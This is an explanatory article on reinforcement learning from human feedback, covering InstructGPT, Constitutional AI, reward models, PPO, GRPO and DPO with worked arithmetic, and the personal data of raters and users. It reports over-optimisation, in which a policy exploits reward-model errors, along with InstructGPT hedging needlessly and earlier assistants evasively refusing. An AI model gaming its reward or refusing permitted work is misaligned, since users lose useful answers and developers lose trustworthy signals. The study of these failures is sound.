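# How human ratings steer generative AI through a learned reward model, and what this means for personal data

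## How people's ratings train a generative model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a generative AI model, which writes text or makes images on request, to produce outputs that people judge to be good. People compare or score a sample of the model's outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements and can then score any output, including the great majority that no person will see. The developer then trains the generative model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Most people who know of the method learned of it through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. RLHF also raises a privacy question, because it uses records of what particular people typed, read and chose.

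### Why a text predictor does not follow instructions

A language model is first pretrained: the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The resulting model continues a prompt by computing a probability for every possible next token, drawing one, adding it to the end and repeating the process. If the prompt is a question, an answer is a plausible continuation, but so is another question, since web pages are full of lists of questions.

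*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models of the same size completed an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Both named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, continued with text about the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator, a deadline in a gambling law and a calendar note for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been tuned further, added only the dates of Bush's two terms. In Lambert's view, most of the ability is already in the pretrained model and later training brings it out, much as a Formula 1 team spends a season improving the car around a fixed chassis.

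OpenAI's researchers had a blunter word for the gap. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the next-token objective "misaligned", because predicting a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. Their tuned model, InstructGPT, wrote about the frog. (They picked the prompt to make the point, as they acknowledge, though not the outputs.)

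### Learning what people want from comparisons

Reinforcement learning can train a model by rewarding it for good outputs. The model tries something, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards whatever earns a higher one. But someone has to supply that number, and for most of what people want from a text, nobody can write down a rule for calculating it.

The problem came up first in robotics. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. People can recognise a good result, but it is hard to write a formula that scores one from the robot's sensor readings. Having a person score every attempt would take too long, because these programs need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The researchers instead had people judge a small sample and trained a reward model to predict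 the rest. A rater watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model learned from those choices while the program practised against its predictions. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on simulated robotics tasks, although the program never saw the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

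Two of their findings carried over to language models. First, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent marks out of ten, so comparison became the standard task. Second, people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers tried collecting all the comparisons at the start and then freezing the reward model, it had learned only part of what mattered in a game from the early clips. As a result, in the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

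### The pipeline, as OpenAI ran it for InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the clearest example for language, because Ouyang and colleagues published its numbers. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test checked, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers'.

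Raters first wrote what they considered a good reply to each prompt, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. This step alone produces a model that answers in roughly the right form. Later steps tune this model further and use a fixed copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how much the tuned model has changed.

Raters then compared different outputs for the same prompt, which a language model can produce because it draws each token by chance. They saw four to nine outputs at a time, scored each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and ranked the set from best to worst. Ranking is efficient because it gives a comparison for every pair of outputs. Four outputs contain six pairs and nine contain 36, so about 33,000 prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before excluding ties. A prompt, its outputs and the rater's choice make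 one record of preference data.

The researchers trained the reward model on those pairs. They took a language model, replaced its last layer so that it produced a single number instead of next-token probabilities, and adjusted it until the output the rater preferred tended to get the higher number. In a side experiment, reward models of this kind predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from 72% of the time, and the choices of raters they had never seen 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, which was about 73%.

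In the last step, the model being tuned, called the policy, received a prompt and wrote an output. The reward model scored the output, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring outputs more likely. The researchers subtracted a KL penalty from the score for drifting from the reference model, to keep the policy from producing odd text that happened to score well. This step ran for 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 prompts, and no person rated any of the outputs during it.

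| Stage | Prompts written by raters | Prompts from customers | What raters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written reply |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Tuning the policy | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The developer can repeat the process by showing raters outputs from the newly tuned policy, retraining the reward model on their choices, and tuning the policy again. This remedies the Pong problem. OpenAI did this sparingly for InstructGPT, and most of the comparisons were of outputs from models that had learned only from example answers.

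Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

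Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the preference for InstructGPT extended beyond the contractors whose data trained it. A separate group of raters who had supplied no training data preferred it at about the same rate. However, InstructGPT showed no less social bias than GPT-3, and it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. It also hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that too many unpredictable factors were involved. The researchers suspected that this happened because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, which led the raters to reward hedging and the reward model to learn that preference.

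### Who does the judging

A reward model learns the judgements of the people who supplied its data, under the instructions they had, and the pumpkin answer is one example. Ouyang and colleagues said that they had tuned their model to the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who directed them, and did not claim to have tuned it to "human values" at large. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups. Usually only one contractor ranked a given set of outputs. Under the written guidelines, raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model.

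Users of a deployed chatbot also supply ratings, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. They are not screened, given guidelines or required to explain their ratings. Users know what they meant by their prompts, which contractors have to guess, but users may also rate an answer highly because it is pleasant.

The judge can also be an AI model. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human ratings for harmlessness with ratings from an AI judge, guided by only about ten written principles. In the first phase, a model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticised its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the model produced two answers to such a prompt, and a multiple-choice question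 asked the AI judge which was better according to a principle. The researchers used the judge's choices as preference data and left the rest of the training pipeline unchanged.

Bai and colleagues moved away from human ratings of harm partly because crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier work had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The resulting assistant dodged questions and kept dodging for the rest of the conversation. The new assistant was meant to explain its objections, and crowdworkers preferred it to the assistants trained on human ratings of harm. Another reason was openness, since anyone can read ten principles but nobody can read tens of thousands of ratings and say what they add up to. That seems right, but the argument is limited because the principles reach the policy only through an AI model's interpretation of them, which is much harder to read. Bai and colleagues still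 used human ratings for helpfulness and trained one reward model on these and the AI model's ratings of harm. Crowdworkers had also written many of the provoking prompts.

### What human ratings still do in 2026

Since then, verifiable rewards and rubrics have partly replaced human ratings. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes both methods. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. With rubrics, an AI judge assesses the output against a list of explicit criteria and combines its verdicts into one score. Rubrics can be used for open-ended tasks that no program can check, but they depend heavily on how good the judge is. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the steps after pretraining, alongside training on example answers and verifiable rewards. He still regards it as essential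 for the tone and style of answers, where preferences are hard to put into words.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further and dropped the conventional reward model altogether, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on a family of language models. DeepSeek uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the model being trained also scores outputs against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its scoring and its writing together. This approach uses "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek claims that it improves performance, but that is the company's own assessment. One company's method is also poor evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do.

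A smaller number of ratings can still have a large influence on training. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which deals with models that generate images as well as text, derives its rubrics from preference data. An AI model reads a pair of outputs and the recorded choice between them, then drafts five candidate rubrics that might explain the choice. A checker applies each rubric to the pair, and any rubric that fails to reproduce the original choice is revised or discarded. The paper presents this check as a weak safeguard against an AI judge amplifying its own quirks. The rubrics that pass are used to produce the reward, so the recorded choices now shape it indirectly.

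### "Value model" and value function

A reward model learns from ratings and scores a finished output. Some writers call it a "human value model", since it models what people value, and Bai and colleagues call it a preference model.

In reinforcement learning, the value function estimates how much reward is likely to follow while an output is still incomplete. The training algorithm uses that estimate to work out whether an output did better or worse than expected. The value function is easy to confuse with the reward model because, in InstructGPT, it was a separate model of the same size that started as a copy of the reward model. The two then diverged during training. The reward model learns directly from people's ratings, while the value function does not.

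### Whose data the pipeline uses

Data protection terms usually come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the *data subject*. The *controller* is the body that decides why and how to process the data, and it is legally responsible for the processing. OpenAI chose the prompts for InstructGPT, wrote the rating instructions and decided what to train, so it fits the definition of a controller for that dataset. The *Working Paper on Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) starts from the GDPR and treats fine-tuning and alignment as a separate stage between pretraining and use. It was published by the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology, which data protection authorities support.

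The data at that stage concern three groups of people, including the raters, whose choices, scores and written answers are recorded. OpenAI could split its contractors into five groups and train a reward model on four of them at a time, which required records of who made each choice. The rating screen also displayed a running clock.

Users supply the prompts. For InstructGPT, these came from customers trying earlier versions in OpenAI's online Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. OpenAI capped the number of prompts from each customer and put each customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set, so its records tied prompts to accounts. It filtered the training prompts for personally identifiable information. Replacing raters with AI judges, as DeepSeek largely has, does little to protect users' data, because judging still requires prompts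 and outputs.

The third group is people whom somebody else mentions. Ouyang and colleagues' invented examples of typical prompts include an email to answer, a chat transcript to summarise and a résumé to rewrite, and real versions of these are full of names. Guidelines for raters can also name people. One for InstructGPT's final evaluation gave the example that an output should not claim Hillary Clinton had been to prison. A model can also name people who weren't in the prompt. Lambert's prompt to Llama was a sentence about the president, and the continuation named Jeb Bush and John McCain. The GDPR's definition of personal data covers only living people, so it includes the words about Bush but not those about McCain, who died in 2018.

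## The mathematics from a rating to a changed output

Two calculations lie between a rater's choice and a different reply on somebody's screen. The first turns choices into scores, and the second turns scores into new probabilities for the outputs. Both are short enough to work by hand for a model that can give only three replies to a prompt. Call the replies A, B and C. Before tuning, the model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Raters have the opposite taste, and the reward model gives the three replies scores of 0, 1 and 3. (Below, exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x, and log is the natural logarithm, which undoes it.)

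### From choices to scores

Raters disagree with each other, and the same rater may choose differently on another day. A useful formula therefore has to predict how often people will choose an output. Most reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers B to A depends only on the gap between their scores:

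chance of B over A = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. B scores 1 and A scores 0, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers B is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.731. The probability is 0.881 for C over B, where the gap is 2, and 0.953 for C over A, where the gap is 3.

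Nobody knows the scores in advance. The developer starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made come out as likely. The training loss for one comparison is:

loss = −log(probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice)

If the rater picks B over A, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.313. If the rater picks A, it is −log 0.269, or 1.313. A reward model that has learned nothing and scores every output the same has a loss of 0.693 on every pair.

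Each comparison pushes the gap a little wider or narrower. The size of the push equals the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater did not choose. When the gap is 1, a rater who picks B widens it with a push of 0.269, and a rater who picks A narrows it with a push of 0.731. If 73.1% of raters pick B, the pushes cancel and the gap settles at 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose B, not how much better B is. A small flaw that every rater spots can produce a wider gap than a serious error that most of them miss.

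InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two independent raters would agree that often if each picked the better output 84% of the time (both right on about 70% of pairs, both wrong on about 3%). If every pair had been equally hard, that accuracy would imply a reward gap of about 1.65. A gap of 1 would mean that each rater picked the better output 73% of the time, which is different from two raters agreeing 73% of the time.

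Adding 10 to all three scores changes none of these predictions. Comparisons can identify only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. Raters compare outputs for the same prompt, so a poem and an answer to a tax question that both score 3 may not be equally good.

Liu, Shi and Sun also show that a reward model needs few additions to a language model. The language model condenses a prompt and an output into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the developer leaves the language model unchanged and fits only the weights, the task is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the difference between the lists for two outputs. In practice, developers adjust the whole network.

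### Rankings, marks and thumbs

InstructGPT's developers broke a ranking of nine outputs into 36 pairs, which all repeated the same nine texts. According to Lambert, mixing those pairs into the data as if they were unrelated made the reward model overfit, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely to predict new ones well. The developers instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses, so a prompt with nine outputs counted no more than a prompt with four.

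The alternative is to model the whole ranking. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp(score), then picks the next in the same way from the outputs that remain. The probability of ranking C first, B second and A third is (20.09 / 23.80) × (2.72 / 3.72) = 0.617. With only two outputs, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Raters often also record how strongly they prefer an answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Developers usually keep only which answer the rater preferred. For Llama 2, Meta tried to use the strength of the preference as well, by subtracting a margin from the gap between the reward model's two scores before calculating the loss. If a rater gave C five points and A two, the margin would be 3. The reward model already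 scores C exactly 3 above A, so the loss rises from 0.049 to 0.693, and training pushes the scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less after the company scaled up its data.

A thumbs-up comes with no second output to compare. The developer can treat σ(score) as the chance that an output gets a thumbs-up, so an output with a score of 1 has a loss of 0.313 if the user approves and 1.313 if not. These losses match those for the pair, but the score now has a fixed zero, so adding 10 to it would predict approval almost every time. A single thumbs-down can also reflect factors such as a hard question or an irritable rater, which a comparison cancels out because both outputs share them. Some methods skip the reward model and tune the policy directly on these labels. Lambert names Kahneman-Tversky Optimization as one, and says researchers have explored such alternatives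 in less detail than comparisons.

A reward model can also be trained directly on marks out of five, by learning to predict the mark with squared error as its loss. If it predicts 3 for an output that a rater marked 5, the loss is 4. More often, developers turn the marks into comparisons. For the public dataset UltraFeedback, developers paired the highest-marked output for each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-marked one.

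### How far the policy should move

The developer now has to choose new probabilities for A, B and C. Let p(y) be the reference model's probability for a reply y, and q(y) the policy's. The standard objective is the average score under q, minus a charge for moving away from p:

objective = average of r(y) under q − β × KL(q, p)

KL(q, p) = sum over all replies of q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. At β = 1, the unchanged model keeps its average score of 0.6, with no penalty. Always writing C scores 3 minus a penalty of log(1 / 0.1), or 2.303, which leaves 0.697, only slightly more than the unchanged model.

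The best policy lies between these two, and algebra finds it exactly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. Since r(y) equals β × log(exp(r(y) / β)), the score can go inside the same logarithm as the charge, which turns the objective into:

β × sum of q(y) × log( p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / q(y) )

The products p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their total Z, and divide each of them by it:

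t(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Substituting Z × t(y) for the product leaves the objective as:

β × log Z − β × KL(q, t)

The policy q appears only in the second term, a penalty that is never negative and is zero only when q and t are identical. So t is the best policy. The developer gets t by multiplying each reply's reference probability by exp(score / β), then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

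| Reply | Reference probability | Score | Multiplier at β = 1 | Product | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.175 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.238 | 0.051 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 20.086 | 2.009 | 0.587 | 0.935 |

At β = 1 the products total 3.424, and dividing each one by that total gives the tuned probabilities. C changes from the least common reply to the most common. The average score rises from 0.6 to 2.0, and the objective reaches log 3.424, or 1.231, well above the 0.697 for always writing C. Halving β squares every multiplier, so C's multiplier becomes 403 and the other two replies become very rare.

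These multipliers grow very fast as β falls. A gap of 3 points multiplies C's odds against A by 20 at β = 1 and by 403 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for their own method, the policy would write something other than C less than once in a hundred million replies. If the reward model has scored C too highly, the same arithmetic makes the policy write a bad reply almost every time.

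β means little without the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Adding a constant to every score, on the other hand, changes nothing, because the constant multiplies all the products equally and the rescaling removes it. That is fortunate, given that comparisons cannot identify the constant.

The formula can only reweight replies that the reference model could already write, so a reply with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. This fits Lambert's view that later training mostly brings out abilities from pretraining, although the formula describes an ideal that no training run reaches exactly.

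### PPO, or getting there in small steps

A calculator is enough to compute t for three replies. A real language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible replies of 100 tokens, and calculating Z would require scoring every one. Developers therefore approach the optimum by trial and error.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. In each round, the training program takes a batch of scored replies, subtracts the KL penalty from each score and compares the result with the predicted score. The difference is the *advantage*. The program then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

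The expectation comes from the value function. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the KL penalty is zero and an accurate value function would predict the average score of 0.6. Subtracting this from each score gives advantages of −0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 2.4 for C. B gains probability even though its score is only a third of C's, because it is above the average.

A single batch is a small and noisy sample, and a large update based on it can wreck the policy. PPO therefore limits how much the program can gain from moving a probability. It takes the ratio of a reply's new probability to its probability at the start of the round, and uses the smaller of two numbers:

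ratio × advantage, or the ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, × advantage

Suppose that C's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The ratio is 1.2 and the contribution is 1.2 × 2.4, or 2.88. Raising the probability further does not increase the contribution. Likewise, once A's probability has fallen from 0.60 to 0.48, lowering it further adds nothing. Taking the smaller number matters when an update moves a probability in the wrong direction. If A's probability rose by half, the contribution would be 1.5 × −0.6, or −0.9. This value would not be clipped, so training would still push the probability back down.

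After the update, the policy writes new replies and the limits start again from its new probabilities. If C stopped at the limit every time, it would take ten rounds to get from 0.10 past 0.587. (With real language models, PPO applies the ratio to each token instead of the whole reply.)

The KL penalty stops this process at the optimum. As C becomes more common, its penalty grows, and as A becomes rarer, it earns a bonus. At the optimum for β = 1, C's score of 3 minus a penalty of 1.769 is 1.231, B's score of 1 plus a bonus of 0.231 is 1.231, and A's score of 0 plus a bonus of 1.231 is also 1.231. Every reply now has the same adjusted score, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

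The clip discourages large moves away from the policy at the start of the current round, while the KL penalty penalizes distance from the reference model, which stays fixed throughout training. Without the KL penalty, the policy could move far from the reference model through many small clipped steps.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Clipping at 20% averaged 0.82. The best version that instead used a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than random. The policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about language models. Still, clipping remains the usual starting point. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes an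 alternative, describes clipping as an approximation to a strict limit on the size of each update that takes little computation.

PPO's main drawback is that it needs a lot of computing resources. The developer has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function together, and generate new text from the policy in every round.

### Replacing the value function with a group average

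In 2024, DeepSeek removed one of those four models, the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), its paper on a model for mathematics, points out that the value function is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while the score usually comes only at the end.

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several replies to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. It then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

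advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group of four replies is A, A, B and C, with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.225, so the advantages are −0.816 for each A, 0 for B and 1.633 for C. PPO with an accurate value function would have given B a positive advantage, but B's score is only average in this group. Larger groups reduce this effect of chance, and DeepSeek used 64 replies per question. The clipped update is the same as in PPO. DeepSeek moved the KL penalty out of the score and into the training objective, with a β of 0.04.

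Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If a program marks answers as right (1) or wrong (0) and one answer in eight is right, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65. If four in eight are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1. When all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no signal for training the policy.

GRPO has since spread beyond DeepSeek, mostly for tasks with checkable answers, and researchers differ on whether to keep the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out and scores answers with a rule-based checker. Leaving out the penalty sets β to zero, so the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies. That is easier to defend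 when a high score means a correct answer than when it means a reward model predicts approval.

### Choosing the best of several replies

A reward model can change what users read even when the policy isn't tuned. In best-of-n sampling, the untuned model writes n replies, the reward model scores them, and the user gets only the top one. With n = 8, the user gets C if at least one reply is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9^8, or 0.570, close to the 0.587 from tuning at β = 1. The user gets A only if every reply is A, which happens 1.7% of the time, and B the remaining 41.4%.

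The tuned policy at β = 1 still writes A 17.5% of the time, so the two methods give different results for the replies people like less. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so C would win just as often if its score were 1.01 or 300, whereas under tuning the size of the gap matters a great deal. Best-of-n also has to generate eight times as much text for every reply, for as long as the product runs. Developers can also use the selected replies as training examples, so a single reply from the new model resembles the best of several from the old one.

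### Removing the reward model: DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same optimum but needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. They started from the formula for t and solved it for the score:

r(y) = β × log(t(y) / p(y)) + β × log Z

Z is still impossible to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels:

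r(C) − r(A) = β × log(t(C) / p(C)) − β × log(t(A) / p(A))

The example confirms this. At β = 1, log(0.587 / 0.1) is 1.77 and log(0.175 / 0.6) is −1.23, so their difference is 3, which equals the gap in scores. Anyone who knows the probabilities before and after tuning can work out the score gaps that would have produced them. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result.

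DPO puts the policy's own probabilities, q, in place of t and trains the policy with the loss that would otherwise have trained the reward model:

loss = −log σ( β × log(q(preferred) / p(preferred)) − β × log(q(rejected) / p(rejected)) )

At the start, q equals p, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Training raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. Each pair's weight depends on how badly the policy currently ranks the two replies. The weight is 0.5 when they score equally, 0.047 when the preferred reply scores 3 points higher, and 0.953 when it scores 3 points lower. This weighting is important. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without it and asked for a summary of a Reddit post, the model wrote the word "when" over and over.

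DPO is much easier to run because the developer needs only the policy, the reference model and a file of comparisons, and training looks like ordinary supervised learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as more stable. In the original experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions, but the largest model had 6 billion parameters and GPT-4 did much of the judging.

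One drawback of standard DPO is that it keeps learning from a fixed set of comparisons, usually between outputs of the model before tuning, whereas PPO and GRPO get scores for replies that the current policy has just written. *DeepSeekMath* compared two versions of a simpler method that trains a model on its own correct answers. One version drew all the answers from the original model, and the other drew them from the model as it improved. They performed about equally at first, but the second was clearly ahead by the end. The test used a small model on mathematics and did not involve DPO, but the reason for the gap, that the old answers resemble the policy's current ones less and less, should apply to DPO too.

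DPO also has no separate reward model to score replies that raters haven't compared. If raters have only compared C with A, the ideal policy at β = 1 has a loss of 0.049 on that pair, but so does a policy that writes A 1.5% of the time, C 5% and B 93.5%. The second policy has halved the probability of C, which raters preferred, and now writes mostly B, a reply that nobody rated. The two losses are equal because the loss depends only on how much the probability of C has changed relative to that of A. A reward model would have given B a score, and the KL penalty would have counted the drift towards B. A real training run starts from the reference model and might not end up with such an extreme policy, but the loss does not rule it out.

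Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that a separate reward model can be the better choice when comparisons are scarce or the preference model may be wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent people's preferences well by itself. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) supports DPO by arguing that reliable reward models are hard to train and that a bad one can do a lot of damage to the policy. That is true, but DPO learns from the same ratings and repeats the raters' mistakes.

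The choice of method also affects which model trains on the rated text. With PPO, the reward model trains on the outputs that raters compared, and those outputs influence the policy only through the reward model's scores, though the prompts may still be reused in training the policy. With DPO, the policy trains directly on the compared outputs, including any names or addresses in them.

### Several scores at once

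Developers may train separate reward models for different qualities people want in a reply, such as helpfulness, safety and brevity. The simplest way to combine their scores is a weighted sum, which Meta has used in tuning chatbots. Since exp(a + b) equals exp(a) × exp(b), each reward model in the sum contributes its own multiplier to every reply.

Suppose that a second reward model, for safety, gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of −2. If the developer ignores it, C's probability at β = 1 is 0.587, as before. Giving the safety score a weight of 0.5 lowers C's total score from 3 to 2 and its probability to 0.343, and B becomes the most common reply. A weight of 1 lowers C's probability to 0.161. The weights, which no rater chose, therefore determine which reply users see most often.

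Reward models with equal weights can still have unequal influence. Score gaps are wider where raters agree more, so a reward model for an obvious quality, such as length, can dominate one for a quality that people disagree about.

### Reward models that explain themselves

The reward models described so far output a number without reasons. A *generative reward model* is a language model that reads the prompt and two replies, writes a critique of them, and then picks the better one. Developers can train it with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 if it picks the same reply as the human rater and 0 otherwise.

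A generative reward model can pick the better of two replies by chance half the time, so its critiques can be unreliable even when its choice is correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written critiques with human critiques of the same replies. In one example, the task was to comfort a friend who had lost a job. The human critic objected that one message brushed the friend's feelings aside with forced cheerfulness, while the generative reward model criticised the phrase "I'm so sorry to hear" in the other message as too sombre.

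Wang and colleagues found that 20% to 30% of correct choices typically came with a flawed critique. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly but gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and one smaller model built for judging did so in 44%. The mismatch was rare in mathematics, where it is much harder to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. An AI model decided whether each critique matched the human one, and the researchers checked the matching methods on only 49 examples, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

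The researchers therefore rewarded good reasons as well as correct choices. A wrong choice still earns 0, but a correct choice earns 1, plus a bonus if the critique makes the same main points as the human one. Training with the bonus gave better results than training on choices alone. Because written critiques are expensive to collect, the researchers also trained an ordinary reward model to predict the reward where no human critique existed.

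It is not settled whether writing a critique improves a reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues describe generative reward models as more accurate and more robust than those that output only a number, but Lambert reports that they tend to do worse than conventional reward models on tests. Their claims partly cover different models, because Lambert also includes general-purpose language models that developers have only prompted to act as judges. A developer can inspect a written critique, but according to Wang and colleagues' evidence, it often doesn't give a good reason for the model's choice.

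### Image generators

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be applied to outputs other than text. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several pictures for each prompt, and according to Lambert, the companies use users' selections to tune their models with RLHF. If three pictures had scores of 0, 1 and 3, the Plackett–Luce model would predict that users select the third 84% of the time. A selection from four pictures gives three comparisons, since the chosen picture was preferred to each of the others. Users supply these ratings as they work and may not think of them as ratings.

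The tuning step has to be adapted for most image generators, which do not produce tokens. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Each step involves a random draw, much as each token does in a language model. The reward model scores the finished picture, and the update makes the steps that led to a high-scoring picture more likely. A KL penalty can compare each step with the one the reference model would have taken.

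DPO is harder to transfer to diffusion models. Its loss requires the probability of a finished output, which a language model computes by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens. A diffusion model can reach the same image by countless paths through the noise, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is infeasible, so developers who apply DPO to image generators must use an approximation.

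## Theoretical results on what a reward model can miss

Suppose the reward model in the three-reply example is wrong about C. It still scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 3, but their true worth to the reader is 0, 1 and 0. C might be a fluent answer with a mistake that raters tend to overlook. Only B is worth anything, so the average true worth of the policy's replies equals the probability that it writes B.

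| Tuning | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| β = 3 | 0.96 | 0.324 |
| β = 1.44 | 1.50 | 0.300 |
| β = 1 | 2.00 | 0.238 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.86 | 0.051 |

A smaller β means stronger tuning. The average score rises with each row of the table, while true worth rises a little, returns to its starting value and then drops sharply. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and experiments with real language models have produced curves of the same shape.

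Tuning makes a reply more common only while its score is above the policy's current average. As 1/β increases, the probability of reply y grows at the rate r(y) − (average score under the policy). B scores 1, so it gains at A's expense until the average score reaches 1, at β = 2.73. After that, C takes probability from both A and B. A developer who watched only the average score would see it rise steadily throughout.

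### What comparisons leave open

More comparisons would not necessarily correct C's score. Take the best case, in which every rater follows the same Bradley–Terry formula and the developer has unlimited comparisons of every pair. The formula then gives the gap between two scores directly:

r(B) − r(A) = log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that favour B over A

Comparisons determine only the gaps between the scores of replies to the same prompt, so adding any constant c(x) to every score r(x, y) for a prompt x leaves the fit unchanged. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, require for this result that each reply win at least one comparison against every other. If every rater chose C over A, widening the gap between their scores would always improve the fit, and no best score would exist.

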